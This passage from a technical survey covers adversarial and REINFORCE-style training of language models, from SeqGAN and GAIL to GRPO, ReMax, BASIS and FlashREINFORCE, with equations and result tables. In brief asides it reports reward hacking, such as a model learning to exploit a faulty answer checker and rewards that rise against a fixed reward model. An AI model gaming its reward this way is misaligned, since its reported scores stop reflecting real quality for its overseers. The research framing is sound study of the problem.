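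SeqGAN's stability depended on how often Yu and colleagues refitted the discriminator. With many policy updates between refits, SeqGAN improved quickly, but the discriminator fell behind the policy and its ratings became misleading. Training was stable when they made only a few policy updates before refitting the discriminator on fresh output. Training the discriminator on several new sets of generated sentences at each refit also helped.

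Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, reported that even after careful pre-training, the policy had trouble getting positive and stable rewards from the discriminator. Their method, MaliGAN, uses the ratio $r=D/(1-D)$. For an optimal discriminator this equals $p_{\text{data}}/\pi_\theta$, an importance ratio that turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over real data:

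$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the maximum-likelihood gradient, so the objective again stays fixed while the reward moves. Because $r$ can be very large, MaliGAN divides each ratio by the batch total and gradually introduces a baseline, until the weights add up to zero. If four sentences have $D$ of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.004, subtracting the mean of $D$ gives the last one an advantage of only 0.002, whereas MaliGAN gives it a weight of 4/7 − 1/4 = 0.32. The other weights grow by the same factor, so here the method makes the update larger but not more accurate.

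The full version of MaliGAN also started each sentence with words from a real one and had the policy write only the ending, which grew longer during training. On a standard collection of news text, MaliGAN lowered *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, from 138 with maximum likelihood to 124. Both results came from a small network with a single recurrent layer.

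### The comparison with maximum likelihood

The tests behind these early successes mostly measured quality, not variety. A model that writes one good sentence over and over does very well on SeqGAN's synthetic test. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this mattered by changing the *temperature*, a setting that, when lowered, makes a model favour its most likely words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.4 improved a maximum-likelihood model's score on the synthetic test from 9.40 to 5.50 without further training, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 6.91 for the best GAN listed in the paper.

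They then compared quality and variety together over a range of temperatures. The table shows results on news sentences. The first column measures how many short word sequences also occur in real text, and the second measures how many the model's sentences share with each other.

| Method | Overlap with real text (higher is better) | Overlap among its own sentences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
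| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| LeakGAN, which gives the policy features from inside the discriminator | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood at temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Maximum likelihood beat LeakGAN on both quality and repetition. Text from SeqGAN and MaliGAN was less repetitive than text from the maximum likelihood model but much worse in quality, and when sampled at a higher temperature, the maximum likelihood model beat them on both measures too. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but tests that used separate language models to score the sentences led to the same conclusion.

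Caccia and colleagues also built their own GAN from the best published ideas and tried 300 configurations of it, compared with 50 for maximum likelihood. The GAN did better than the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN code but still did worse than maximum likelihood. Its best configurations used a lot of pre-training and the smallest learning rate, so they stayed close to the maximum-likelihood solution. Output variety fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. A survey, *Neural Language Generation* (2020), likewise reported that adversarial training made language models worse and was extremely sensitive to initial weights and settings.

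### ScratchGAN: training without a head start

If pre-training did most of the work, it was unclear whether the adversarial reward could teach a policy much at all. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training language GANs from Scratch*, removed maximum-likelihood training altogether. Their model, ScratchGAN, learned with REINFORCE and three main changes:

- The discriminator rated the text after every word, with a reward of $2D-1$. A discriminator judging only whole sentences could reject all early attempts, which would leave the policy nothing to learn from.
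- Each update used 512 or 768 sentences, to reduce gradient variance.
- Dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation kept the discriminator from memorising the real sentences.

The reward $2D-1$ lies between −1 and 1. It is zero when the discriminator can't distinguish real samples from generated ones, so at that point there is no constant for a baseline to remove.

The main measure used a separate network to convert sentences into vectors, then calculated the distance between the distributions of real and generated vectors. Lower distances are better. On news sentences, a model like SeqGAN with word-by-word rewards but no pre-training reached 0.084, and ScratchGAN reached 0.015. The team added large batches, discriminator regularisation, pre-trained word vectors and a moving-average baseline one after another. Large batches helped most and regularisation also helped substantially, though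 the order may have affected how much each change seemed to contribute.

Training was also reliable. In 50 runs with different random seeds, the distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run collapsed. But the two networks had to be balanced carefully. In the best settings for news text, the discriminator's learning rate was about 98 times the policy's. The discount factor was 0.23, so a reward three words later counted for about 1 percent of its value.

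The comparison with maximum likelihood was mixed. On sentences from Wikipedia, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured a distance of 0.045 for ScratchGAN, 0.118 for maximum likelihood and 0.036 for real training sentences. But on news text, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood. Perplexity favours a model trained to minimise it, but its samples also looked worse than those from maximum likelihood. In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, one reviewer called it a stretch to describe the two methods as comparable, and another suspected that the maximum-likelihood model was weak. ScratchGAN showed that REINFORCE could learn from a moving reward with no supervised training of the policy, but it gave no clear reason to prefer that to maximum likelihood.

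### Imitating expert movements

Adversarial training did much better at controlling simulated robots. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a discriminator to distinguish an expert's actions in each situation from the policy's. The policy's reward was $-\log(1-D)$, the form with a fixed objective in the derivation above. In each round, they collected new behaviour, then took one gradient step on the discriminator, followed by one TRPO step on the policy.

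Ho and Ermon chose TRPO because it limits how much a noisy gradient can change the policy in each update. They also used a critic with generalised advantage estimation to reduce the noise, and collected 50,000 state–action pairs per update on the harder tasks. The table compares their method with behavioural cloning, which trains the policy directly to copy the expert's actions. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 percent and the expert gets 100 percent.

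| Robot | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | −4% | 101% |
| | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 1% | 101% |
| | 25 | 95% | 100% |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 0% | 73% |
| | 25 | 24% | 102% |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 39% | 76% |
| | 25 | 77% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% |
| | 240 | 59% | 108% |
| Reacher (an arm) | 4 | 82% | −61% |
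| | 18 | 98% | 89% |

Each demonstration contained only about 50 state–action pairs. Cloning usually fails with so few because a small mistake takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations don't cover. Adversarial imitation lets the policy practise in such situations and rewards it for returning to expert-like behaviour. Cloning did better on Reacher, however. Except for Reacher, the results in the table come from one trained policy per setting, so they don't show how often training fails.

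The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed but requires a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as TRPO needed to train the expert from the true reward. For the humanoid, that was 75 million state–action pairs.

The networks started from random weights, so learning from a moving reward doesn't always require pre-training. Control was probably easier than text for several reasons. The discriminator scored single actions instead of whole sentences, the critic reduced the noise in the gradient, and TRPO limited the effect of the noise that remained. The test was also easier, because a robot can get a full score by running well in just one way, whereas a text generator should produce text as varied as its data.

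### What caused the failures in text?

Gradient variance was part of the problem. Large batches helped ScratchGAN more than any other change, and SeqGAN averaged several completions to reduce the same variance. But a larger batch also gives the discriminator more examples per step, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues also credited large batches with stabilizing the competition between the generator and discriminator. No experiment separated this effect from the reduction in variance.

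Training fails in a different way if the discriminator's output $D$ is 0 for every response the policy is likely to give. The exact gradient is then zero, so neither a larger batch nor a better baseline can help. Rating every word reduces this problem, because even a poor policy can write a plausible first word or two. A discriminator that learns too little is just as harmful, because it gives misleading ratings, as in SeqGAN. Training it more doesn't necessarily fix this, since ScratchGAN failed with five discriminator updates per policy update.

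The discriminator is more likely to reject samples from a weak starting policy, and pre-training avoids this by starting from a stronger one. Pre-training also makes the adversarial reward look more useful than it is, because the model is already good and adversarial training may only make its output less varied. ScratchGAN showed that pre-training isn't necessary for generating single sentences. But it was never tested with pre-training, so whether pre-training would help a well-tuned system remained unknown.

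Variety is also lost because a policy learns only from what it samples. It gets no signal about real sentences that it never writes, however high their reward would be, whereas maximum likelihood trains on those sentences directly. SeqGAN's update makes this worse, because positive rewards without a baseline lead to committal learning. But Caccia and colleagues included a learned baseline among the options for their GAN, and the GAN still did worse than maximum likelihood.

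### Discriminators for large language models

Work from 2026 gives the discriminator a smaller job. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used it to teach style, while an automatic check determined whether the answer was correct. Their method, VARL, starts from a capable language model and trains it with GRPO and the reward

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf 1[\,y\text{ is correct}\,]\times D\big(\phi(y),x\big),$$

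where $\phi$ extracts the features that the policy should imitate, such as a summary of a story's plot. An incorrect answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

They tested it on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** The share of programs that passed all tests rose from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as with the correctness reward alone. That reward taught the model to rewrite whole programs, whereas VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers.
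- **Writing stories.** A judge model preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. They were also more varied than stories trained on another judge's preferences alone.
- **A number puzzle with a faulty checker.** True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent with little cheating. With the checker's reward alone, the model learned to exploit the fault.

Damani and colleagues designed their method with the earlier problems of adversarial training in mind. They restrict the discriminator to chosen features because one that reads raw text may pick up superficial differences, such as length or formatting, and destabilise the policy. They use $D$ itself as the reward because unbounded functions of $D$ can give the gradient a high variance. The policy and the discriminator start as copies of the same model, and the discriminator keeps learning throughout the policy's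 training.

With these precautions, mode collapse did not recur in the main results, and adding the discriminator made the output more varied than it was with the other reward alone. The discriminator easily detects patterns that the model repeats often, so it gives them a lower reward. It still worked poorly as the only reward. When the model was trained to fix bugs using only the discriminator's reward, it learned to make small edits but did not fix more bugs.

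*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a similar loop without a correctness check. Its discriminator also receives only chosen features, and researchers can refit it during training on the policy's recent responses. The reward is $\log D$, which stays informative even when the discriminator recognises almost all of the policy's responses. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to increase this reward.

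## Why did REINFORCE return for training language models?

REINFORCE had performed poorly in the adversarial experiments on text generation, and researchers who trained language models on human preferences mostly chose PPO instead. PPO had worked well on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers expected its clipping to protect against large, noisy updates. OpenAI used it in 2020 for models that summarise Reddit posts and in 2022 for InstructGPT, and popular open-source software later adopted it too. From 2023, however, many developers returned to simpler relatives of REINFORCE that have no critic, because PPO was computationally demanding and experiments suggested that fine-tuning a language model involves few of the difficulties PPO was designed to handle.

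### The case against PPO

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a critic helps when the environment is random, because it averages over many possible continuations, or slow, because its prediction can replace a long simulation. Neither condition applies to a language model that answers single prompts. The environment is deterministic, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token, and a frozen reward model always gives the same response the same reward. It is also fast, since generating and rating a whole response usually takes less than ten seconds for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

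Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, added an argument about the starting point. Most of the earlier failures with text involved networks that started from random or weak parameters. A pretrained model already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes its scores small. Measured on the network's final outputs, before they become probabilities, the average squared length of a token's score is

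$$1-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2 .$$

This is almost 1 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, 0.18 if two tokens share it 90 to 10, and 0.02 if they share it 99 to 1.

Small scores make a bad update less destructive, but they don't make the gradient easier to estimate, because the gradient shrinks too. The estimate can become less reliable as the policy grows more certain, as in the example with rewards of 11 and 10. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for PPO's protection against huge updates more than it reduces the need for a good baseline.

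Ahmadian and colleagues also argued for treating the whole response as one action. PPO treats each token as an action and the text so far as a state. Since the text changes predictably and the reward model rates only the finished response, the problem reduces to a single choice for each prompt. The updates from one response are

$$\underbrace{(R-b)\sum_t s_t}_{\text{whole response as one action}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_t\big(G_t-b(h_t)\big)\,s_t}_{\text{each token as an action}},$$

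where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, $h_t$ the text before it and $G_t$ the reward-to-go. If the only reward comes at the end, $G_t=R$ for every token, and the two updates differ only in their baselines. The one-action version needs one number per prompt, which one or more extra responses can supply. The token version needs a prediction for every prefix, and so usually a critic. If there is a KL penalty on each token, the one-action version also multiplies each score by the penalties on earlier tokens, which adds some noise but no bias.

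### ReMax

Plain REINFORCE, with no baseline, was still not good enough. When Li and colleagues used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the gradients were large and erratic and the model performed poorly. They attributed this to differences in reward between prompts. In one batch from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data they still ranged from about −8 to 7.6.

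ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy response to the same prompt, a baseline that adapts to both the prompt and the current policy. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with a learned reward model, it reached about the same reward as PPO. In evaluations by GPT-4, it also improved on the supervised starting model more than PPO or DPO did.

ReMax generates two responses per prompt and trains only the language model, whereas PPO generates one response and also trains a critic. Generation was usually faster than training, so ReMax was faster overall. On four GPUs, PPO fitted only after moving some of its optimiser data to slower memory, and one pass through 33,000 samples took 2.9 hours. ReMax took 2.0 hours when it also moved this data and 1.8 hours when it didn't. Removing the critic saved about 46 percent of the GPU memory and eliminated four settings that need tuning.

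The simpler algorithm did not prevent reward hacking. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against a public reward model and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With 20,000 prompts from one dataset, that rate rose from 92.8 to 94.8 percent, but with 40,000 prompts it fell back to 92.8 percent.

### Back to Basics

Ahmadian and colleagues ran the broader comparison. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH. For each task and model, every method that used a reward model shared the same frozen one. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with human-written summaries for TL;DR and with the preferred responses in the dataset for HH. The table gives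 the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, which imitates the best-rated of four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-by-token policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
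| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE matched or outperformed the token-by-token method, which supports treating the whole response as one action. Leave-one-out did better still, so reducing noise was worthwhile when it added no bias. But generating four responses per prompt also gives each update more data, so the better baseline may not explain the whole gain.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested two of PPO's components. On HH with Llama, they varied $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on its critic's predictions of later rewards. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where those predictions no longer bias the gradient, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The bias from relying on the critic therefore outweighed the benefit of less noise here. PPO's clip affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly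 improved the results.

They also added random noise to the rewards, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. Leave-one-out lost much less reward than RAFT at the two higher levels. RAFT learns only from the top-rated response, so noise can make it imitate a poor one, whereas leave-one-out uses all the responses, so random errors partly cancel. The test did not include PPO, so it gives no evidence that leave-one-out handles noise better than PPO. It also used random errors, which are less dangerous than the errors that a frozen reward model repeats throughout training.

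### Was PPO badly tuned?

PPO's worst result, on HH with Llama, is suspicious because its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for leave-one-out with four responses. The token-by-token method in the table is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without clipping or importance ratios. It won 52.3 percent of its comparisons, while PPO won 32.0 percent. Since clipping made little difference in the separate test, a poor choice of $\lambda$ may explain much of that 20-point gap. This fits the criticism of PPO's critic, but it also means a better-tuned PPO could have come much closer.

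Other work also suggests that PPO can work well on this task but takes care to set up. *REBEL* (2024) lists a PPO win rate of 77.6 percent on TL;DR with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, ten points above the PPO figure in *Back to Basics* and almost equal to leave-one-out's 77.9. These numbers come from different experiments, so small gaps mean little, but a ten-point gap is large. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia models and found that larger models gained more, as OpenAI had reported. They listed more than 20 implementation details that matter for such a reproduction.

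Differences in quality were smaller in an independent implementation. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced a leave-one-out trainer for the company's open-source library, reported that leave-one-out was about as good as PPO and consistently better than DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Leave-one-out also used 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast. The savings in memory and time are therefore better established than any advantage in quality.

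Evidence also comes from larger models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, using the same learned reward for PPO and REINFORCE. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) then chose leave-one-out for Llama 3.3, which is the same size, because earlier results with similar reward models had clearly favoured it over PPO and DPO. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. With two other reward models, the same algorithm reached 80.7 and 69.8, so the choice of reward model changed the score by up to 17 points.

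Each of these comparisons used a learned reward model that stayed fixed while the policy trained. The judges were mostly other language models, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024, became popular through its use in DeepSeek R1. Most later evidence on methods without a critic comes from this kind of training, in which a program checks the answers. GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratios and clip, but replaces the critic with a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage from the mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the group's rewards:

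$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each of the others gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns to maximise. Let $p$ be the success rate on a prompt. With large groups and pass–fail rewards, GRPO divides that prompt's gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and since

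$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big),$$

it maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 1 to 2 percent then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. With a learned reward, two responses rated 0.51 and 0.50 get the same advantages as two rated 1 and 0. This speeds up learning on prompts with low reward variance, but it also amplifies the reward model's small errors there.

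GRPO also divides each response's update by its length $T$. The multiplier on the response's score is then $\hat A/T$, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token wrong answer. This encourages the policy to make its wrong answers longer. Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes both divisions and only subtracts the group mean.

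### Batch-wide baselines

Using the group mean as a baseline has practical drawbacks. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. If the model solves a prompt 90 percent of the time, this happens in 43 percent of groups of eight. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, found that about 60 percent of GRPO's samples were in such groups early in training and more than 80 percent later. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because a prompt that the model almost always solves has a gradient close to zero under any baseline. Groups also cause delays, since the learner can't compute any advantages until the slowest response finishes.

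REINFORCE++, a 2025 method, subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch instead of a group mean, so it needs only one response per prompt. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), it also applies the KL penalty to each token and uses PPO's importance ratios, which let it update several times on the same batch. But easy and hard prompts then share the same baseline. If the model solves a prompt 90 percent of the time and the batch average is 50 percent, almost every response to that prompt gets a positive advantage.

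### Remembering each prompt's success rate

Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt. They store two numbers, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, and use $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ as the baseline. After each response with reward $r$, which is 1 or 0, they update the numbers to

$$\alpha\leftarrow\rho\,\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\rho\,\beta+1-r .$$

The more the policy has changed since it last answered that prompt, the smaller the factor $\rho$ is and the less old results count. For example, with $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=2$, the estimated success rate is 0.75, so a failure gets an advantage of −0.75. If $\rho=0.9$, the estimate then drops to 0.66. The advantage uses the estimate from before the update, so the baseline does not depend on the new response.

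They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with access to Python and tested it on five competitions. When the model answered each problem 32 times and gave its most common answer, its accuracy was 63.8 percent with their method and 60.4 percent with GRPO. But the average accuracy of single answers was nearly the same, at 56.0 and 55.7 percent. Their method also chose prompts of medium difficulty more often, so the baseline may not have caused the difference.

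Xu and Ding also report that, in a simulation, collecting responses without groups was 4.35 times as fast. The simulated system started 48 tasks and kept the first 24 to finish. In real training, this would favour tasks that the model can finish quickly.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, estimate success rates with the help of other prompts in the batch. Before training, they generate 64 responses to each prompt and record the share $\hat p$ that are correct. To predict the current success rate, they use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ (here unrelated to the failure count above):

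$$\hat V_\beta=\frac{\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-\hat p+\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}} .$$

A prompt with a starting success rate of 20 percent has a predicted rate of 65 percent at $\beta=0.5$. At each step, the method chooses the $\beta$ that best fits the latest rewards across the batch, then refines each prompt's prediction with a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards.

At one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave a mean squared error 69 percent lower than the batch mean's. It was also more accurate than the mean of eight responses to the same prompt. Gong and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three versions of the loss: GRPO, GPG (which has no importance ratios) and GSPO (which uses one ratio for the whole response). The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks. Every method generated 512 responses per step,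 but BASIS trained for half as many steps as the others.

| Baseline | GRPO loss | GPG loss | GSPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, one response per prompt | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.8 |
| Batch mean, one response per prompt | 43.1 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| BASIS, one response per prompt | 47.3 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Group mean, eight responses per prompt | 47.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |

Without a baseline, performance collapsed under two of the three losses, so even a strong pretrained model can still need variance reduction. BASIS came close to the eight-response methods, and its training runs took about seven hours less. However, it also used 64 initial responses to each of 17,398 prompts. That is about 1.1 million responses, compared with 76,800 during the BASIS run and 153,600 for GRPO with groups. Generating the initial responses took a few hours on the same machine, so the method saves the most when developers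 reuse them in several runs.

### FlashREINFORCE

In November 2026, a team at NVIDIA showed that one response per prompt and a simple batch mean can support very long training runs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, designed their method for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses while others keep updating the model. By the time a response is ready, the policy may be several updates ahead of the one that started it. For a batch of $B$ responses, the update is

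$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}m_i\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\,s_{i,t},$$

where $\bar R$ is the batch mean, $T_i$ the response's length, $\rho_{i,t}$ a token's importance ratio and $s_{i,t}$ its score. The learner uses each batch once and then discards it. The factor $m_i$ is either 1 or 0 and removes whole responses that are too out of date.

To set $m_i$, the learner compares each sampled token's probability when the model generated it, $p$, with its current probability, $q$:

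$$d=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.6, $d$ is 0.02. The learner drops the whole response if the average of $d$ over its tokens exceeds a threshold, set between 0.001 and 0.01 in the experiments. Dropping only individual tokens would not be enough, because the remaining tokens would still follow text that the current policy might no longer write.

Dividing by $T_i$ brings back one of the biases that Dr. GRPO removed. Hu and colleagues accept it because a batch mean can otherwise give long failures too much influence. Suppose a batch contains two correct answers of 100 tokens, each with an advantage of 0.5, and two wrong answers of 300 tokens, each with an advantage of −0.5. If every token counts equally, the wrong answers have three times the total weight of the correct ones. Averaging within each response first gives the correct and wrong answers equal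 weight. A group mean causes less of this imbalance when responses to the same prompt have similar lengths.

Hu and colleagues tested each choice by replacing it with a common alternative. The experiments used different Qwen-based models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| Alternative | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning only from successes, without a batch mean | Accuracy of 9.8 instead of 36.2 percent; the model stopped using its Python tool |
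| Giving every token equal weight | Share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8 to 45.3 percent in about 150 updates |
| Filtering single tokens | Accuracy on one benchmark fell from a peak of 51.9 to 26.3 percent by update 1,237 |
| No filter | Accuracy of 30.6 instead of 33.7 percent after about 5,900 updates |

Some of these failures appear only in long runs. The run without a filter levelled off after about 4,000 updates, while the filtered run kept improving. With the full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates on responses from policies about four updates old, and its accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7 to 33.7 percent. A 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 1,450 updates on responses from policies about eight updates old.

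In the most informative comparison, Hu and colleagues changed only the baseline and how they divided the 128 responses in each update among prompts. One run used 128 prompts with one response each and subtracted the batch mean. The other used 32 prompts with four responses each and subtracted the group mean. Over almost 4,000 updates, accuracy was on average 0.43 percentage points higher with the batch mean, but in the evaluations after update 3,000 it was 0.22 points higher with the group mean. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.8 points between checkpoints, so the two methods were equally good for practical purposes.

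### Would a batch mean work with a learned reward?

The problems in that comparison suited a batch mean because the starting model solved each of them between 20 and 80 percent of the time. If the success rates were spread evenly over that range, the batch mean would estimate each prompt's own mean with an average squared error of 0.03. The leave-one-out baseline with four responses averages only three pass–fail results, so its squared error would be about 0.07. The batch mean would thus be more accurate, even though it ignores the prompt. This advantage disappears when success rates vary more between prompts. Gong and colleagues measured the batch mean's squared error and found that it nearly doubled when the standard deviation of the success rates rose from 0.21 to 0.31.

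Learned rewards can differ far more between prompts, because training on comparisons doesn't fix each prompt's zero point. Suppose the prompts' mean rewards have a standard deviation of 5, and the rewards for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. As an estimate of a prompt's mean reward, the batch mean then has a squared error of 25, compared with 0.33 for leave-one-out with four responses. Li and colleagues observed a wide range of rewards, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice. For learned rewards, comparing responses to the same prompt therefore seems safer than relying on the results with checked answers.

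Stored estimates can remove such offsets only while the reward model stays the same. Xu and Ding's running estimate gives old results less weight when the policy changes, but not when the reward model changes. BASIS generates responses before training, and these would need new ratings every time the reward model is refit.

Gong and colleagues ran one small test with a learned reward. They trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons from HH, kept it fixed and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Late in training, BASIS earned higher rewards than REINFORCE or REINFORCE++, each with one response per prompt. They reported only the reward model's ratings, so the higher rewards could reflect better answers or more successful reward hacking.

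## Can the gradient be taken through the reward model instead?

A reward model is a neural network, so its output, unlike a human verdict, has a derivative with respect to its input. This derivative shows how to change a response to raise its reward, but REINFORCE doesn't use it.

### Pathwise gradients

The *pathwise* or *reparameterised* gradient requires an action that depends smoothly on the policy's parameters once the randomness is fixed. A Gaussian policy, whose action is $y=\mu+\sigma z$ with a standard normal $z$, meets this condition. The gradient with respect to the mean is then the average slope of the reward, while REINFORCE estimates the same quantity from the reward's value and the score, $z/\sigma$:

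$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb E[r(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[r'(\mu+\sigma z)\big]}_{\text{pathwise}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(r(y)-b)\,z/\sigma\big]}_{\text{REINFORCE}} .$$

Suppose the policy's mean is 0 and the reward is $-(y-1)^2$, so the best action is 1 and the gradient is 2. The pathwise estimate from one sample is $2-2\sigma z$, with variance $4\sigma^2$. The table compares it with REINFORCE.

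| Estimator | Variance at $\sigma=1$ | Variance at $\sigma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 30 | 114 |
| REINFORCE, mean reward as baseline | 18 | 8.1 |
| REINFORCE, best constant baseline | 14 | 8.06 |
| Pathwise | 4 | 0.04 |

As the policy becomes more certain, the pathwise variance falls to zero, but even the best constant baseline leaves REINFORCE with a variance of 8. The difference grows with the number of choices. If the policy sets 100 such numbers at once and the reward is the sum of 100 such terms, the pathwise variance for each mean is still 4 at $\sigma=1$. REINFORCE with the mean baseline has a variance of 612 for each mean, because the other 99 choices add noise to the shared reward.

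Adding a constant to a learned reward doesn't change its slope, so the reward's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the pathwise gradient.

### Getting past discrete tokens

A reward model for text turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and its output has a derivative with respect to that vector. But the chain of derivatives breaks at the random draw of the token. A *relaxation* restores the chain by replacing the draw with a smooth approximation.

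The most common one starts from an exact way of sampling. Add random noise $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, to each token's log-probability $\ell_i$, and pick the token with the highest total. The *Gumbel-softmax* keeps the noise but replaces the pick with a weighted blend of all tokens:

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

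If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of $\tau=1$, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $\tau=0.1$. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a real token but makes the gradient noisier.

The reward model's input is then a mixture of embeddings that corresponds to no real word. The *straight-through* estimator avoids this by giving the reward model the real token and using the mixture only to calculate derivatives. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) lists several variants that reduce the remaining noise, including one that averages over up to 1,000 extra noise samples.

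Both methods are biased because they use the reward's slope between tokens, where the reward has no meaning. Suppose a token is $y=1$ with probability $p$ and $y=0$ otherwise. The reward functions $y$ and $y-3y(1-y)$ both equal 1 at $y=1$ and 0 at $y=0$, so no comparison of real texts can distinguish them. The correct derivative of the expected reward with respect to $p$ is 1 for both. But the second function has a slope of −2 at $y=0$ and 4 at $y=1$. At $p=0.1$, the simplest straight-through estimate for this function averages −1.4, so training makes the better token less likely.

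REBAR, which George Tucker and colleagues published in 2017, uses the relaxation to reduce noise without adding bias. Let $z$ be the noisy totals, $y$ the token they select, and $c(z)$ the reward of the corresponding blend. Then draw a second set of totals $\tilde z$ at random from those that would select the same token. The estimate is

$$\hat g=\big(r(y)-c(\tilde z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)+\nabla_\theta c(z)-\nabla_\theta c(\tilde z).$$

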